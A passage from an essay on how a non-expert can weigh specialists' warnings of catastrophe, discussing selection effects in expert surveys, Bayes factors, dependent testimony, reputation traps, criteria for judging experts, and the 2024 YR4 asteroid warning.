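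| 2009, faculty at selected departments | 72% of 47 | 12% of the other 884 |
| 2011–12, De Cruz and De Smedt | 73% of 271 | 24% of the other 531 |
| 2020, faculty at a wider range of departments | 69.5% | 19% of 1,770, including the specialists |

The obvious explanation is selection, since people who believe in God have more reason to spend their lives on arguments about God. The other explanation is that philosophers of religion know those arguments best and find them convincing. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* says they are the relevant experts, and that a philosopher of language may never have engaged seriously with the question. It also argues that selection affects the rest of the profession. Students who see philosophy as hostile to religion may leave if they are religious and stay if they are not. If so, 16% could be too low for the same sort of reason that 70% could be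 too high. Selection might also have affected the physicists in the black-hole case, because any who found the astronomers convincing may have gone to work with them.

Knowing what the specialists believed earlier in life helps us choose between the explanations. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, analyzed anonymous questionnaires from 139 philosophers of religion, who described why they had entered the field and how their beliefs had changed. Fifty gave religious identity or experience as a reason, and 46 gave philosophical interest. Ten, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. De Cruz compares this to the philosophy of sport, which is more likely to appeal to people who like sport.

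Seventeen of the 139 had gone from belief to unbelief, and 13 had gone the other way. De Cruz also reports that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics had once been believers, while 11 of the 85 current theists had once been unbelievers. Of these 118 people, 86 began as believers, and 12 of them (14%) lost their faith. The other 32 began as unbelievers, and 11 of them (34%) became believers. Sorting people by their current views makes study seem to favour atheism because more of them began as believers.

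Of these people, 86 started as believers and 85 are believers now. The field's theism therefore seems to come from who joins it, as the selection explanation predicts. It is harder to tell how studying the arguments affects people, because some changed their minds before they had specialized in anything. One professor lost her faith in her first year at university, during a course that covered philosophy of religion, and said she had been trying to understand what happened to her ever since. Her change of mind may have brought her into the field, and the same could be true of an atheist who became a believer. The questionnaire also would not have reached people who changed their minds and left the field.

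Study might also strengthen whatever belief a person arrived with. According to Kraay, Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols argue that philosophers of religion are prone to this because people who are clever and already have firm opinions favour evidence for their own side most strongly. Kraay finds their evidence from the field's writings unpersuasive. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God more highly and atheists rated arguments against God more highly, but the same pattern would appear if people had formed their beliefs by judging the arguments. On balance, an outsider should learn rather little about God from the 70%.

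### Climate scientists

Earth scientists show the same pattern on a question that the specialists got right. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 Earth scientists on whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes. So did 75 of the 77 climatologists who published mainly on climate change, compared with 47% of economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels.

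The climatologists were right, though someone who knew nothing about the climate could have explained these numbers by selection too, supposing that people who fear global warming become climatologists and people who aren't worried become economic geologists. The evidence that the climatologists were right doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, greenhouse gases should warm the air near the ground and cool the stratosphere far above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Instruments have recorded warming near the ground and cooling in the stratosphere.

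The two patterns are also about the same size. In De Cruz and De Smedt's survey, the odds that a specialist was a theist were almost nine times the odds for other philosophers. The odds that a publishing climatologist accepted human influence were about eight times the odds for Earth scientists in general, though this figure is rough because only two of the 77 climatologists disagreed. So even a very large gap between specialists and everyone else does not show whether the specialists chose their field because of what they already believed or learned something there.

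Near-unanimity may be better evidence. In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Frances considers selection effects as one way philosophers who hold minority views might explain away the majority against them. But he thinks no realistic selection effect could account for 99% of thousands of specialists being highly confident. In the student example, if 20% of students would be alarmed about a danger that wasn't real, they would have to be about 400 times as likely as the calm students to enter the field before 99% of its members were alarmed.

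Some fields do select people that strongly. Hardly anyone who thinks homeopathy is nonsense becomes a homeopath, so a survey of homeopaths would find near-unanimity that is worthless as evidence. A debate would not help an outsider much either, since *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* predicts that a homeopath would sound more technically literate than its author, who does not believe in homeopathy. Frances's argument works better for fields that people enter for many different reasons. A student can become a climate scientist out of interest in oceans, ice or clouds without having any opinion about whether people are warming the planet.

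The opinions of other Earth scientists have since moved closer to those of the climatologists. Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues ran a similar survey and reported in 2021 that 91% of 2,780 Earth scientists thought the planet was warming mostly because of human activity, as did 98.7% of the 153 whose climate expertise the team had confirmed. Their question was more demanding than the earlier survey's, though the samples differ. Philosophers' opinions did not shift comparably between 2009 and 2020. Selection into climatology cannot explain why the climate specialists' view spread to people who had chosen other careers.

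### Telling learning from selection

The schoolteacher can't wait ten years to see whether the physicists change their minds, but she can ask whether the astronomers were studying this kind of black hole before anybody thought it was dangerous. If they had been cataloguing them for 20 years when one of them did the frightening calculation, they did not choose the subject out of fear, and each one's alarm keeps most of its original factor of 4.75. If people who had already read the warning founded the field to study it, the factor is closer to 1.25. In an established field, the answer may differ between generations, and the older members' opinions would then deserve more weight than those of students who joined after the warning.

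A university could also ask new graduate students in their first week whether they are alarmed, and ask them again five years later. If 80% are alarmed both times, the astronomers' confidence mostly reflects who applied. If the figure rises from 20% to 80%, something persuaded the students after they arrived, perhaps the calculation or perhaps the company of alarmed colleagues. The survey has to include students who left the field. Otherwise, if everyone who stops believing leaves, the field will appear to convince everyone who studies it.

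Bennington (2020) argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that an expert's testimony sometimes carries extra weight because the expert used to believe the opposite. One of his examples is Richard Muller, a physicist who had been skeptical about climate change but came to accept that the world was warming at the reported rate and that humans were the main cause. Selection cannot easily explain Muller's opinion, since belief in the conclusion was not what drew him to the subject. His change of mind also seems to have gone against his interests, because he had publicly criticized earlier climate research and some of the money for his own study came from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil.

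Bennington thinks a change of mind should count only if it looks as if it came from evidence and nothing suggests that bias caused it. He discusses Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has suggested that an alien craft may be in our solar system. Loeb risks his reputation by saying this, which might mean that he has good evidence. But a claim about aliens also brings attention, so someone who wanted fame might take the same risk. It isn't clear that Loeb ever thought otherwise. An astronomer who suddenly announced that the universe was ending would raise the same doubt about motive. Converts may also exaggerate how skeptical they used to be, because it makes a better story. Timothy Hand's change of mind about mirror bacteria is more persuasive than most because he could say which step of the immune response he had overlooked.

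A single convert is weak evidence. If 1,000 physicists examine a claim and 1% of them change their minds in each direction, there will be about ten new believers and ten new skeptics, and a newspaper could fill an article with either group. The schoolteacher needs to know both numbers and how many people started on each side, as the philosophers of religion showed.

The cleanest evidence would come from people who did not choose the question. Suppose a university picks three physicists by lot, pays each to spend a month on the astronomers' calculation, and keeps them from discussing it. If they are as good at judging it as the people in the first example, each one's alarm multiplies the odds of danger by the full 4.75, because nobody's prior beliefs decided who would look. Three alarmed physicists would multiply the odds by about 107, while three alarmed specialists from the self-selected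 field would multiply them by less than 2. If two of the physicists were alarmed and one was not, the odds would rise by only about 40%, because a physicist is 16 times as likely to be unconcerned if there is no danger as if there is.

Volunteers would not do as well as scientists chosen by lot, because a physicist with other work to do and little credit to gain from checking a strange claim will probably volunteer only if she already finds it plausible or wants to refute it. David Relman came fairly close to choosing by lot when he asked immunologists and ecologists about mirror bacteria, because they had not sought out the subject. But he chose whom to ask, and an outsider would want to know how many of those he asked were unconvinced and did not join the 38 authors.

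## Working out what other scientists' lack of concern shows

Universities seldom pick physicists at random to check a frightening calculation, so the schoolteacher will mostly hear from physicists whom nobody asked to check it. Nearly all of them are calm, but their calm is evidence of safety only to the extent that they would be less calm if the danger were real. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is reassuring only if it has a working battery, because an alarm without one would stay silent during a fire.

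Four numbers determine how much one physicist's lack of concern is worth:

- q is the chance that the physicist has examined the claim.
- s is the chance that a physicist who hasn't looked is unconcerned.
- m is the chance that a physicist who has looked is unconcerned even though the danger is real.
- r is the chance that a physicist who has looked is unconcerned when there is no danger.

Bayes factor for danger = ((1 − q)s + qm) / ((1 − q)s + qr)

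The top line is the chance of finding the physicist unconcerned if the danger is real, and the bottom line is the chance if it isn't. The term (1 − q)s appears in both because a physicist who hasn't looked is equally likely to be unconcerned in either case, so the lines differ only because of physicists who have looked.

Suppose 95% of physicists who haven't looked into the danger are unconcerned. Of those who have, 95% are unconcerned if the danger isn't real, but only 10% are if it is. For someone who started at a 20% chance of danger, the table shows how the updated chance depends on the share of physicists who have looked into it.

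| Share of physicists who have looked | Bayes factor for danger | A 20% chance of danger becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| Half | 0.55 | 12% |
| One in twenty | 0.96 | 19% |
| None | 1 | 20% |

One physicist's lack of concern is strongly reassuring if every physicist has looked into the warning, but hardly reassuring at all if only one in twenty has.

Asking more physicists would do little to make up for this. With one in twenty having looked, a survey of 100 physicists should find about 95 unconcerned if there is no danger and about 91 if there is. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that more than nine in ten physicists are not worried, whether or not the danger is real. In principle, the schoolteacher could distinguish 91% from 95% with a very large survey, but only if she knew s to within a point or two, and she has no way of knowing it that precisely. She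 would do much better to find the five physicists in the 100 who have looked, since four or five of them should be worried if the danger is real and probably none if it isn't.

Scientists also differ in how carefully they look at a warning. A physicist who gives the paper ten minutes might miss a real danger 80% of the time, in which case his lack of concern is only weak evidence against the danger, with a Bayes factor of 0.84. Timothy Hand's first reaction to mirror bacteria was that mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He was from the right field, but that reaction was roughly equivalent to a ten-minute look.

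### When scientists agree because they follow one another

The formula assumes that a physicist who hasn't looked has learned nothing, but physicists talk to each other. One of them may be calm because a colleague read the paper and told her it was wrong. Goldman concluded that this sort of second-hand agreement adds nothing if the second person merely follows the first. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more by polling the disciples, even though each disciple is right as often as the guru is.

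He proved this with conditional probabilities. In the black-hole case, let D stand for "the danger is real", X for "the first physicist is unconcerned" and Y for "the second physicist is unconcerned". The Bayes factor for danger from both opinions together is

[Pr(X | D) / Pr(X | not D)] × [Pr(Y | X and D) / Pr(Y | X and not D)]

The first fraction is the weight of the first physicist's opinion alone, which is 0.11 if he has checked the calculation. The second fraction is what the other physicist's opinion adds. If she is a disciple, she is certain to agree with him whether or not the danger is real, so her fraction is 1 divided by 1. If she agrees with him 80% of the time regardless of whether he is right, her fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Her opinion adds something only if she is less likely to agree with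 him when he is wrong than when he is right.

She could do the calculation herself without consulting him, or she could listen to his reasons and look for flaws he had missed. If she listens, and would catch half of his mistakes and agree with him 95% of the time when he is right, her agreement has a Bayes factor of 0.50 divided by 0.95, or 0.53, and the two opinions together have a Bayes factor of about 0.06. If she starts from scratch and is as good as he is, the combined Bayes factor is about 0.01.

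Goldman concluded that a novice can't decide between two camps by counting the experts in each. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not expect a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that people might treat experts' opinions as independent until they have some reason not to. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. This seems true of physicists, who learned from the same few textbooks.

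David Coady thinks Goldman went too far. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) denied that what he called the "non-independence principle" holds in general. This principle says that someone who knows that several opinions all come from one source should let only one of them influence her. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady objects that Goldman keeps the probabilities fixed when they ought to change. Those probabilities are supposed to measure how far the evidence makes it rational to believe something. Sensible people who can't predict the weather may still be good judges of who can, so their trust in a forecaster is evidence about the forecaster.

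This is a real objection, and an example shows how much difference it makes. Suppose the schoolteacher cannot tell whether the first physicist checked the calculation properly or only skimmed it, and thinks the two equally likely. If he skimmed it, he would be unconcerned 95% of the time whatever the truth. His lack of concern then has a Bayes factor of 0.55. Suppose also that a colleague who has never opened the paper, but knows how he works, says she trusts him on this. She would say so 90% of the time if he had checked it properly and 30% of the time if he had skimmed it. Her endorsement lowers the Bayes factor from 0.55 to 0.33, and the same endorsement from a second colleague who judged him independently would lower it to 0.19.

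So followers do count, as Coady says. Ten of them would lower the figure to 0.11, but even a thousand could not lower it further, because 0.11 is the figure we would reach if we were certain that the first physicist had checked. A single physicist who did the calculation herself would lower it from 0.55 to 0.06.

This shows that Goldman's principle is wrong, though his algebra is right. If the danger is real, a physicist who is still calm probably only skimmed the paper, and his colleague would be less likely to vouch for him. In the example, she vouches for him 36% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Her vouching depends on whether the danger is real even though she knows nothing about black holes, so she is not the kind of follower that Goldman's proof covers. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive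 for climate science. He points out that even if most climate scientists had taken their conclusion from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett argues that agreement adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty in advance. In his example, someone cheating in a logic exam sees that two students, Beth and Chad, have given one answer and a third student has given the opposite one. All three are equally good at logic, so the cheat should go with the majority, unless he saw Chad copy from Beth. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey had objected that Chad's answer should still count if he made sure Beth was reliable before he copied her. Barnett agrees that this would be a reason to trust Beth's answer, but says the reason is Chad's good opinion of her rather than his matching answer. If Chad had formed that opinion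 and then missed the exam because he was ill, the cheat would have just as much reason to trust Beth.

By this rule, people who have never met may still not be independent. Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chick's sex, one from its head movements and one from its strut, each right 90% of the time. One person uses the first method and says that a bird is female. Millions of people use the second and say that it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions of judgments count as one observation, and the bird is equally likely to be male or female. Physicists who all dismissed the black hole because of one textbook theorem would also count as one observation if none of them ever misapplied it. In practice people do misapply theorems, so having a second and third physicist work through it would give some protection against mistakes, but none if the theorem didn't apply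 to this kind of black hole.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews economists' work on how agreement of this sort can build up even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and each physicist's quick reading of the paper gives the right answer two times out of three. The physicists give their opinions in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If the first two say that the black hole is harmless, a third whose own reading worried her is outvoted two to one, so she reasonably says that it is harmless too. The fourth learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position as she was. From then on everyone agrees, whatever their own reading suggested. The run of agreement will be wrong one time in five, even if ten thousand physicists join it. If all ten thousand had written down their opinions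 before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong. Coady himself uses this literature to show what is true in Goldman's principle, and gives only a qualified defence of judging by how many people agree.

The reliability of hearsay also depends on how much being wrong matters to the people who repeat it. Alexandra disagrees with Coady's view that a rumor generally deserves more belief as it spreads, and mentions the medieval rumors that Jews murdered Christian children, which spread because they fit what people already believed. But Alexandra also cites research showing that workplace rumors tend to be accurate and to become more so over time, partly because they matter to the people who repeat them and somebody in the building usually knows the truth. A physicist who tells a colleague over lunch that the black hole is nonsense loses nothing if he hasn't checked, and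 perhaps nobody else at the table has checked either.

### The astronomers can follow one another too

The same arithmetic applies to the people giving the warning. If one astronomer did the frightening calculation and thirty others accept it because they respect her, the schoolteacher still has only one calculation. Their acceptance may make the schoolteacher surer that it is competent, but it isn't a second calculation. If all thirty repeated the calculation with the same computer program and the same telescope data, an error in either would have misled them all. This problem adds to the selection effect, because a field that attracts people who already believe the claim can also contain people who learned it from the same teacher, as most members of MoreRight had.

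The 38 authors who warned about mirror bacteria did better than this, because the experts Esvelt and Relman consulted looked for a mistake before they agreed. That is the second of Goldman's routes to an opinion of one's own. Their signatures are therefore much stronger evidence than one signature, but weaker than 38 independent ones, because the authors all started from the same argument.

### What taking a danger seriously can do to a reputation

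Some physicists might not look at the calculation because they are afraid of what their colleagues would think. Huw Price, a philosopher of science, has argued that this is common and dangerous. He, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded a center at Cambridge to study risks to human survival. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be neglected because of their bad reputation.

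Price calls the problem a "reputation trap". Scientists who take a disreputable idea seriously become disreputable themselves, so other scientists stay away, and those who remain can't improve the idea's reputation because nobody respectable will listen to them. He says this does little lasting harm for most ideas, because scientists eventually reach the right answer. But if the idea is a warning of catastrophe, a delay of thirty years could be fatal. Price therefore argues that the greater the possible loss, the lower the probability at which scientists should investigate a danger.

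Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had detected heat from nuclear reactions in a tabletop apparatus at room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and physicists came to regard the subject as pseudoscience. A few researchers continued to report unexplained heat. Price complains that other scientists use circular reasoning when they ignore those reports because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience, since they know it only from the failure of the early attempts. He thinks that a 5% chance that cold fusion is real would justify investigating it, and that the evidence puts the chance above that.

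He also cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who discovered that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and Barbara McClintock, who discovered genes that move within a cell's DNA. All three met with disbelief or neglect before they won Nobel prizes. His examples also include the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in freezing weather in 1986 although engineers had warned that the cold could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members.

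The Nobel prizewinners are weak evidence, because they are the ones who turned out to be right. Price conceded in an application for research money that history contains far more fringe ideas that were never vindicated. Challenger is better evidence, but of a slightly different problem. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, describes how managers at the company that made the boosters at first accepted their engineers' advice and recommended a delay. After a NASA official said he was appalled, the managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Their risk of annoying an important customer was greater than their risk of looking foolish to other scientists, but the effect on the evidence was the same. Nothing about the seals had changed between the two recommendations, so the second gave no information about whether the seals would hold.

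Cold fusion is the best test of the argument, because people eventually did look into it again. Google spent about $10 million on a new search by several universities, and in 2019 the researchers reported in Nature that they had found no evidence of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons claimed. They added that they hadn't managed to create all the conditions that might be necessary, so the question was not completely closed. This result should have made other scientists slightly less interested. Yet the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that the Google paper had prompted his group to start its own experiments, and that people who had tried earlier had considered the subject "a career ender". If a negative result brought his group into the field, something other than the evidence had been keeping them out, so Price is probably right that the trap existed.

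But Price was much too optimistic about cold fusion itself. He had bet, at long odds, that within three years at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In March 2019 he wrote that one of the inventors was much more likely than not to have what he claimed. A few months later three physicists judged the bet and ruled against Price. He could point out that physicists were less united than their silence suggested. When the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to examine the evidence in 2004, a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, though the other two thirds were not. Price says that growing interest in cold fusion doesn't guarantee that it is real.

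The formula shows why the existence of the trap and the truth of the claim are separate questions. Suppose all the physicists have looked at the black hole, but half of the worried ones pretend not to be. If the danger is real, 10% are unconcerned and another 45% pretend to be, so 55% say they are unconcerned. If it isn't real, 95% are unconcerned and another 2.5% pretend to be, which makes 97.5%. The Bayes factor of a calm statement therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.56. It rises to 0.91 if nine in ten of the worried physicists pretend, and to exactly 1 if all of them do. The trap also discourages physicists from looking, which lowers q and so also moves the Bayes factor toward 1.

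However strong this pressure becomes, it can't push the Bayes factor above 1. At most, it makes the physicists' calm worthless as evidence, which leaves the schoolteacher with the same estimate she had after hearing the astronomers. For silence to count in favor of the danger, physicists would have to be more likely to keep quiet when the danger is real than when it isn't, as in a cover-up, and she would need separate evidence of that. An astronomer who says that nobody dares to agree with him may be telling the truth, but that doesn't support his warning, because the same could be true of someone who claims to have built a perpetual-motion machine.

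The pressure can also work in the other direction. In a department where everyone else is frightened of the black hole, an astronomer who has found a reason to be calm may find it easier to say nothing, in which case the others' alarm is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

### Questions to ask the physicists

The schoolteacher can learn a lot about why the physicists are calm without understanding their physics. She can first ask who has published a rebuttal. If nobody has, she should suspect that few physicists have looked, although someone may have found the mistake and never written it up, because refuting a strange claim takes time and earns little credit. So she should also ask the calm physicists whether they have read the astronomers' paper themselves and, if not, whose judgement they are relying on. Their answers give her an estimate of q. One survey of AI researchers provided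 a similar estimate by asking how familiar they were with the basic concepts of AI safety. If forty physicists all name the same colleague, she has found only one check, and she should read what that colleague wrote.

It would help to collect some of the answers anonymously. If 3% of physicists say publicly that they are worried and 20% say so anonymously, the public figure is partly a result of the trap. If the figures are about the same, she can stop worrying that physicists are hiding their opinions, but some may still be too embarrassed to look.

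When there is a rebuttal, the schoolteacher should find out whether it states the claim correctly, which is easier than judging whether the rebuttal is right. She can compare its summary with the astronomers' own, or ask one of them whether it is accurate. A physicist who proves that ordinary black holes are harmless, when the warning concerns a rare kind, may have done excellent work. But he would probably have written the same paper if the danger were real, so she should treat him almost as someone who hasn't looked at the warning. She should be a little careful with the astronomers' answer, because people whose argument has failed sometimes say that their critics misunderstood it. Astronomers who say this should be able to point to the sentence in the rebuttal that misstates their claim.

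She should then ask which step the rebuttal's author rejects, and whether that step falls within the author's field. An objection may also address only part of the worry, as when scientists dismissed the risk from mirror bacteria because nobody was close to making any.

Two rebuttals that reject different steps are usually stronger evidence than two that reject the same step for the same reason, because a single mistake is less likely to have spoiled both. But they are weaker evidence if each physicist accepts the step that the other rejects. Suppose one says that the black hole could not move as the astronomers describe, but that its effects would spread if it did. The other says that it could move that way, but that its effects would not spread. If the schoolteacher trusts them equally and has nothing else to go on, she should give each step an even chance, which leaves one chance in four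 that both are true.

Some physicists won't name a step at all. They will say that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. That is a good reason to think the warning improbable before reading it. But if the schoolteacher started with low odds for that reason, she shouldn't lower them again each time a physicist repeats it.

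## Checks an outsider can make on the claim

If few physicists have read the astronomers' paper, the schoolteacher has to look at the astronomers and their claim instead. Goldman's five sources of evidence are a good place to start: the rival experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most are harder to use for a catastrophe that has never happened, and people can fake all five.

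### Judging the people who give the warning

A novice who can't follow the arguments may still learn something from watching a debate. If the astronomers answer every objection while the physicists leave theirs unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe that the astronomers know more. This test works as well for a predicted catastrophe as for any other claim, because the novice can watch the debate before the outcome is known. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, adds that the test may be unfair to people with accents and may favor groups with money to spend on communication. The schoolteacher would do better with a written exchange in which each side has a month to reply.

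Agreement from other experts is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A long list of names can give a misleading impression of such agreement. Clark notes that scientific papers sometimes list famous people who contributed little or nothing. The schoolteacher had hoped to find a cosmologist's name on the astronomers' paper, but such a name may be there only for prestige. If the journal prints a statement of what each author did, as some do, she should read it.

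Degrees, university posts and prizes reflect the judgment of people who were able to assess the work. They show that the astronomers are good at astronomy, but not that they can predict the end of a universe, since nobody has earned a degree by doing that correctly. Genuine credentials can also mislead. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that the people who spread doubt about climate science found allies such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and also created their own institutions and prizes.

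To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies test the drugs they think most promising, but a reader should still discount a company's praise for its own drug. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because then the colleagues who confirm a result share it. He mentions fields that exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to attract money. The astronomers could be doing this, since fear of a black hole would bring in money for many telescopes. If so, the schoolteacher should give their warning less weight, though a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

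People can also hide an interest. Levy describes how the tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. This research looked like ordinary science. It is also easy to accuse the other side of bias, as climate skeptics do when they say climate scientists are after grants.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone can tell today whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. A person who repeatedly gets such things right must know something that other people don't. This check can't work for predictions that the universe will end, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. The record of such predictions can contain only failures and undecided cases, however good the forecasters are. The astronomers'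 record on smaller questions is still useful, but they can make it look better by making many predictions and mentioning only the successes.

A good record may also be luck. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin and also listened to the colleagues with the best public records so far. The community ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other, and respect was a less reliable sign of accuracy. The best early records often belonged to lucky scientists. Once others had adopted their opinions, everyone made similar predictions, so the records no longer distinguished good judges from bad ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Astronomers who are famous for one or two successes have much shorter records than that.

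### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) offers criteria meant for anyone with a high-school education and web access. The outsider judges whether scientists have the expertise to know, are honest, and respond to other people's evidence and arguments, then looks for a consensus among those who meet these criteria.

Anderson ranks expertise on a ladder with laypeople at the bottom. Above them are people with science degrees, scientists from other fields, scientists from other fields with a relevant skill such as statistics, and scientists trained in the field. The top three steps are active researchers in the field, researchers whose work others rely on, and the field's leaders. The weight of an opinion rises especially steeply across these three. As with Bob's circles, the schoolteacher needs a separate ladder for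 each part of the claim. The top steps are also easier to reach in a small field. If twenty people study universe-ending black holes and all cite one another, each will look influential.

The signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. An outsider can look for these before any catastrophe, but Clark objects that noticing when someone has left out inconvenient data takes a lot of background knowledge. A careful liar will also avoid the more obvious signs. Finding no signs shows at most that the astronomers believe what they say, and frightened people can believe things that are wrong.

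Anderson's third test is what she calls epistemic responsibility. Scientists fail it if they avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, promote crackpot theories on other subjects, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. Her example of the last is a man who says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that this is no answer. But Anderson acknowledges that a false reply, such as that two of the animals were reptiles, would have had the form of a rational answer. So anyone who can invent a new technical reply each time can avoid failing on this ground.

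The rule about the press needs some adjusting for catastrophes, depending on how soon they are expected. Astronomers who thought the universe would end in three weeks could reasonably call a newspaper before submitting a paper to a journal, but if they thought it would end in a thousand years, they would have time to go through the journal first.

Anderson recommends checking for a consensus in reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, and reports from bodies such as national academies. She shows that this is easy for global warming, where a web search led to a survey of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. There would be no such literature on a newly announced black hole. A small field can also produce a consensus by counting only its own members as experts. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is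 a consensus. Hardwig also advised suspending judgment, but this doesn't help the schoolteacher.

### Six questions about the claim itself

Goldman and Anderson mostly judge people. The schoolteacher can also ask questions about the claim, and these don't require the catastrophe to have happened:

- Have the specialists written out the argument with its numbers?
- Has someone with no stake in the answer recalculated it?
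- Does it predict anything that people could observe before the catastrophe?
- Has nature already run the test?
- Do the specialists answer the strongest objection?
- Have they said what would change their minds?

Specialists can fake good answers to these questions too. They can write down invented numbers, get a friend to recalculate them, and reply only to their weakest critics. They can predict something that would have happened anyway, which is no evidence for their claim (a Bayes factor of 1), or say they would change their minds after an observation that nobody can make. They can also describe a natural experiment so that it doesn't quite match the danger. The questions are most useful when the answers are specific enough for other people to check.

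### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

A recent asteroid warning shows what good answers look like. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, and within a week astronomers saw that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. It was between 40 and 100 meters wide, large enough to severely damage the area it hit. The impact probability passed 1% on January 27, 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal asteroid warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls the asteroid the most significant impact threat in almost two decades.

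The European Space Agency, or ESA (2025), put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1.2% on January 29. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* reported that NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an object that large, and ESA's at 2.8%. Within days, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, and a day later ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put it at 0.001%.

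| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 29, 2025 | 1.2% | ESA |
| February, at the peak | 3.1% from NASA, 2.8% from ESA | Smithsonian Magazine |
| One day after the record | 1.5% | Smithsonian Magazine |
| Soon afterwards | 0.28% | Smithsonian Magazine |
| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN |
| February 25 | 0.001% | ESA |

It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then collapse, so this pattern doesn't show that the astronomers panicked and then backed down. Suppose the first measurements show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a strip 1.3 million kilometers long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometers wide, so if it lies on the strip, the chance of impact is 1%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 430,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Further measurements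 usually shorten the strip enough to exclude Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026) reports that Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, said in January 2025 that the odds commonly rise before they fall to zero.

The miss doesn't show that 3% was wrong, because about 97 of every 100 such warnings should end without an impact. An outsider with a list of past warnings can also check whether the astronomers' probabilities are accurate without waiting for an impact. If they are, at most a third of the asteroids that reach 1% should go on to reach 3%. Otherwise more than 1% of them would hit Earth. So if most 1% warnings rose to 3% before falling, the astronomers would be getting their numbers wrong.

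The asteroid case does well on the six questions. The astronomers published their numbers, and three groups calculated the probability: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, ESA's coordination center and a service called NEODyS. ESA described the other two groups' estimates as independent, and the slightly different peak probabilities suggest that nobody was simply copying. But the groups used much the same telescope observations, so their agreement doesn't show that the observations were right. NASA and ESA also have some stake in the answer because they run programs to defend Earth against asteroids. To their credit, they published the lower numbers as soon as they had them.

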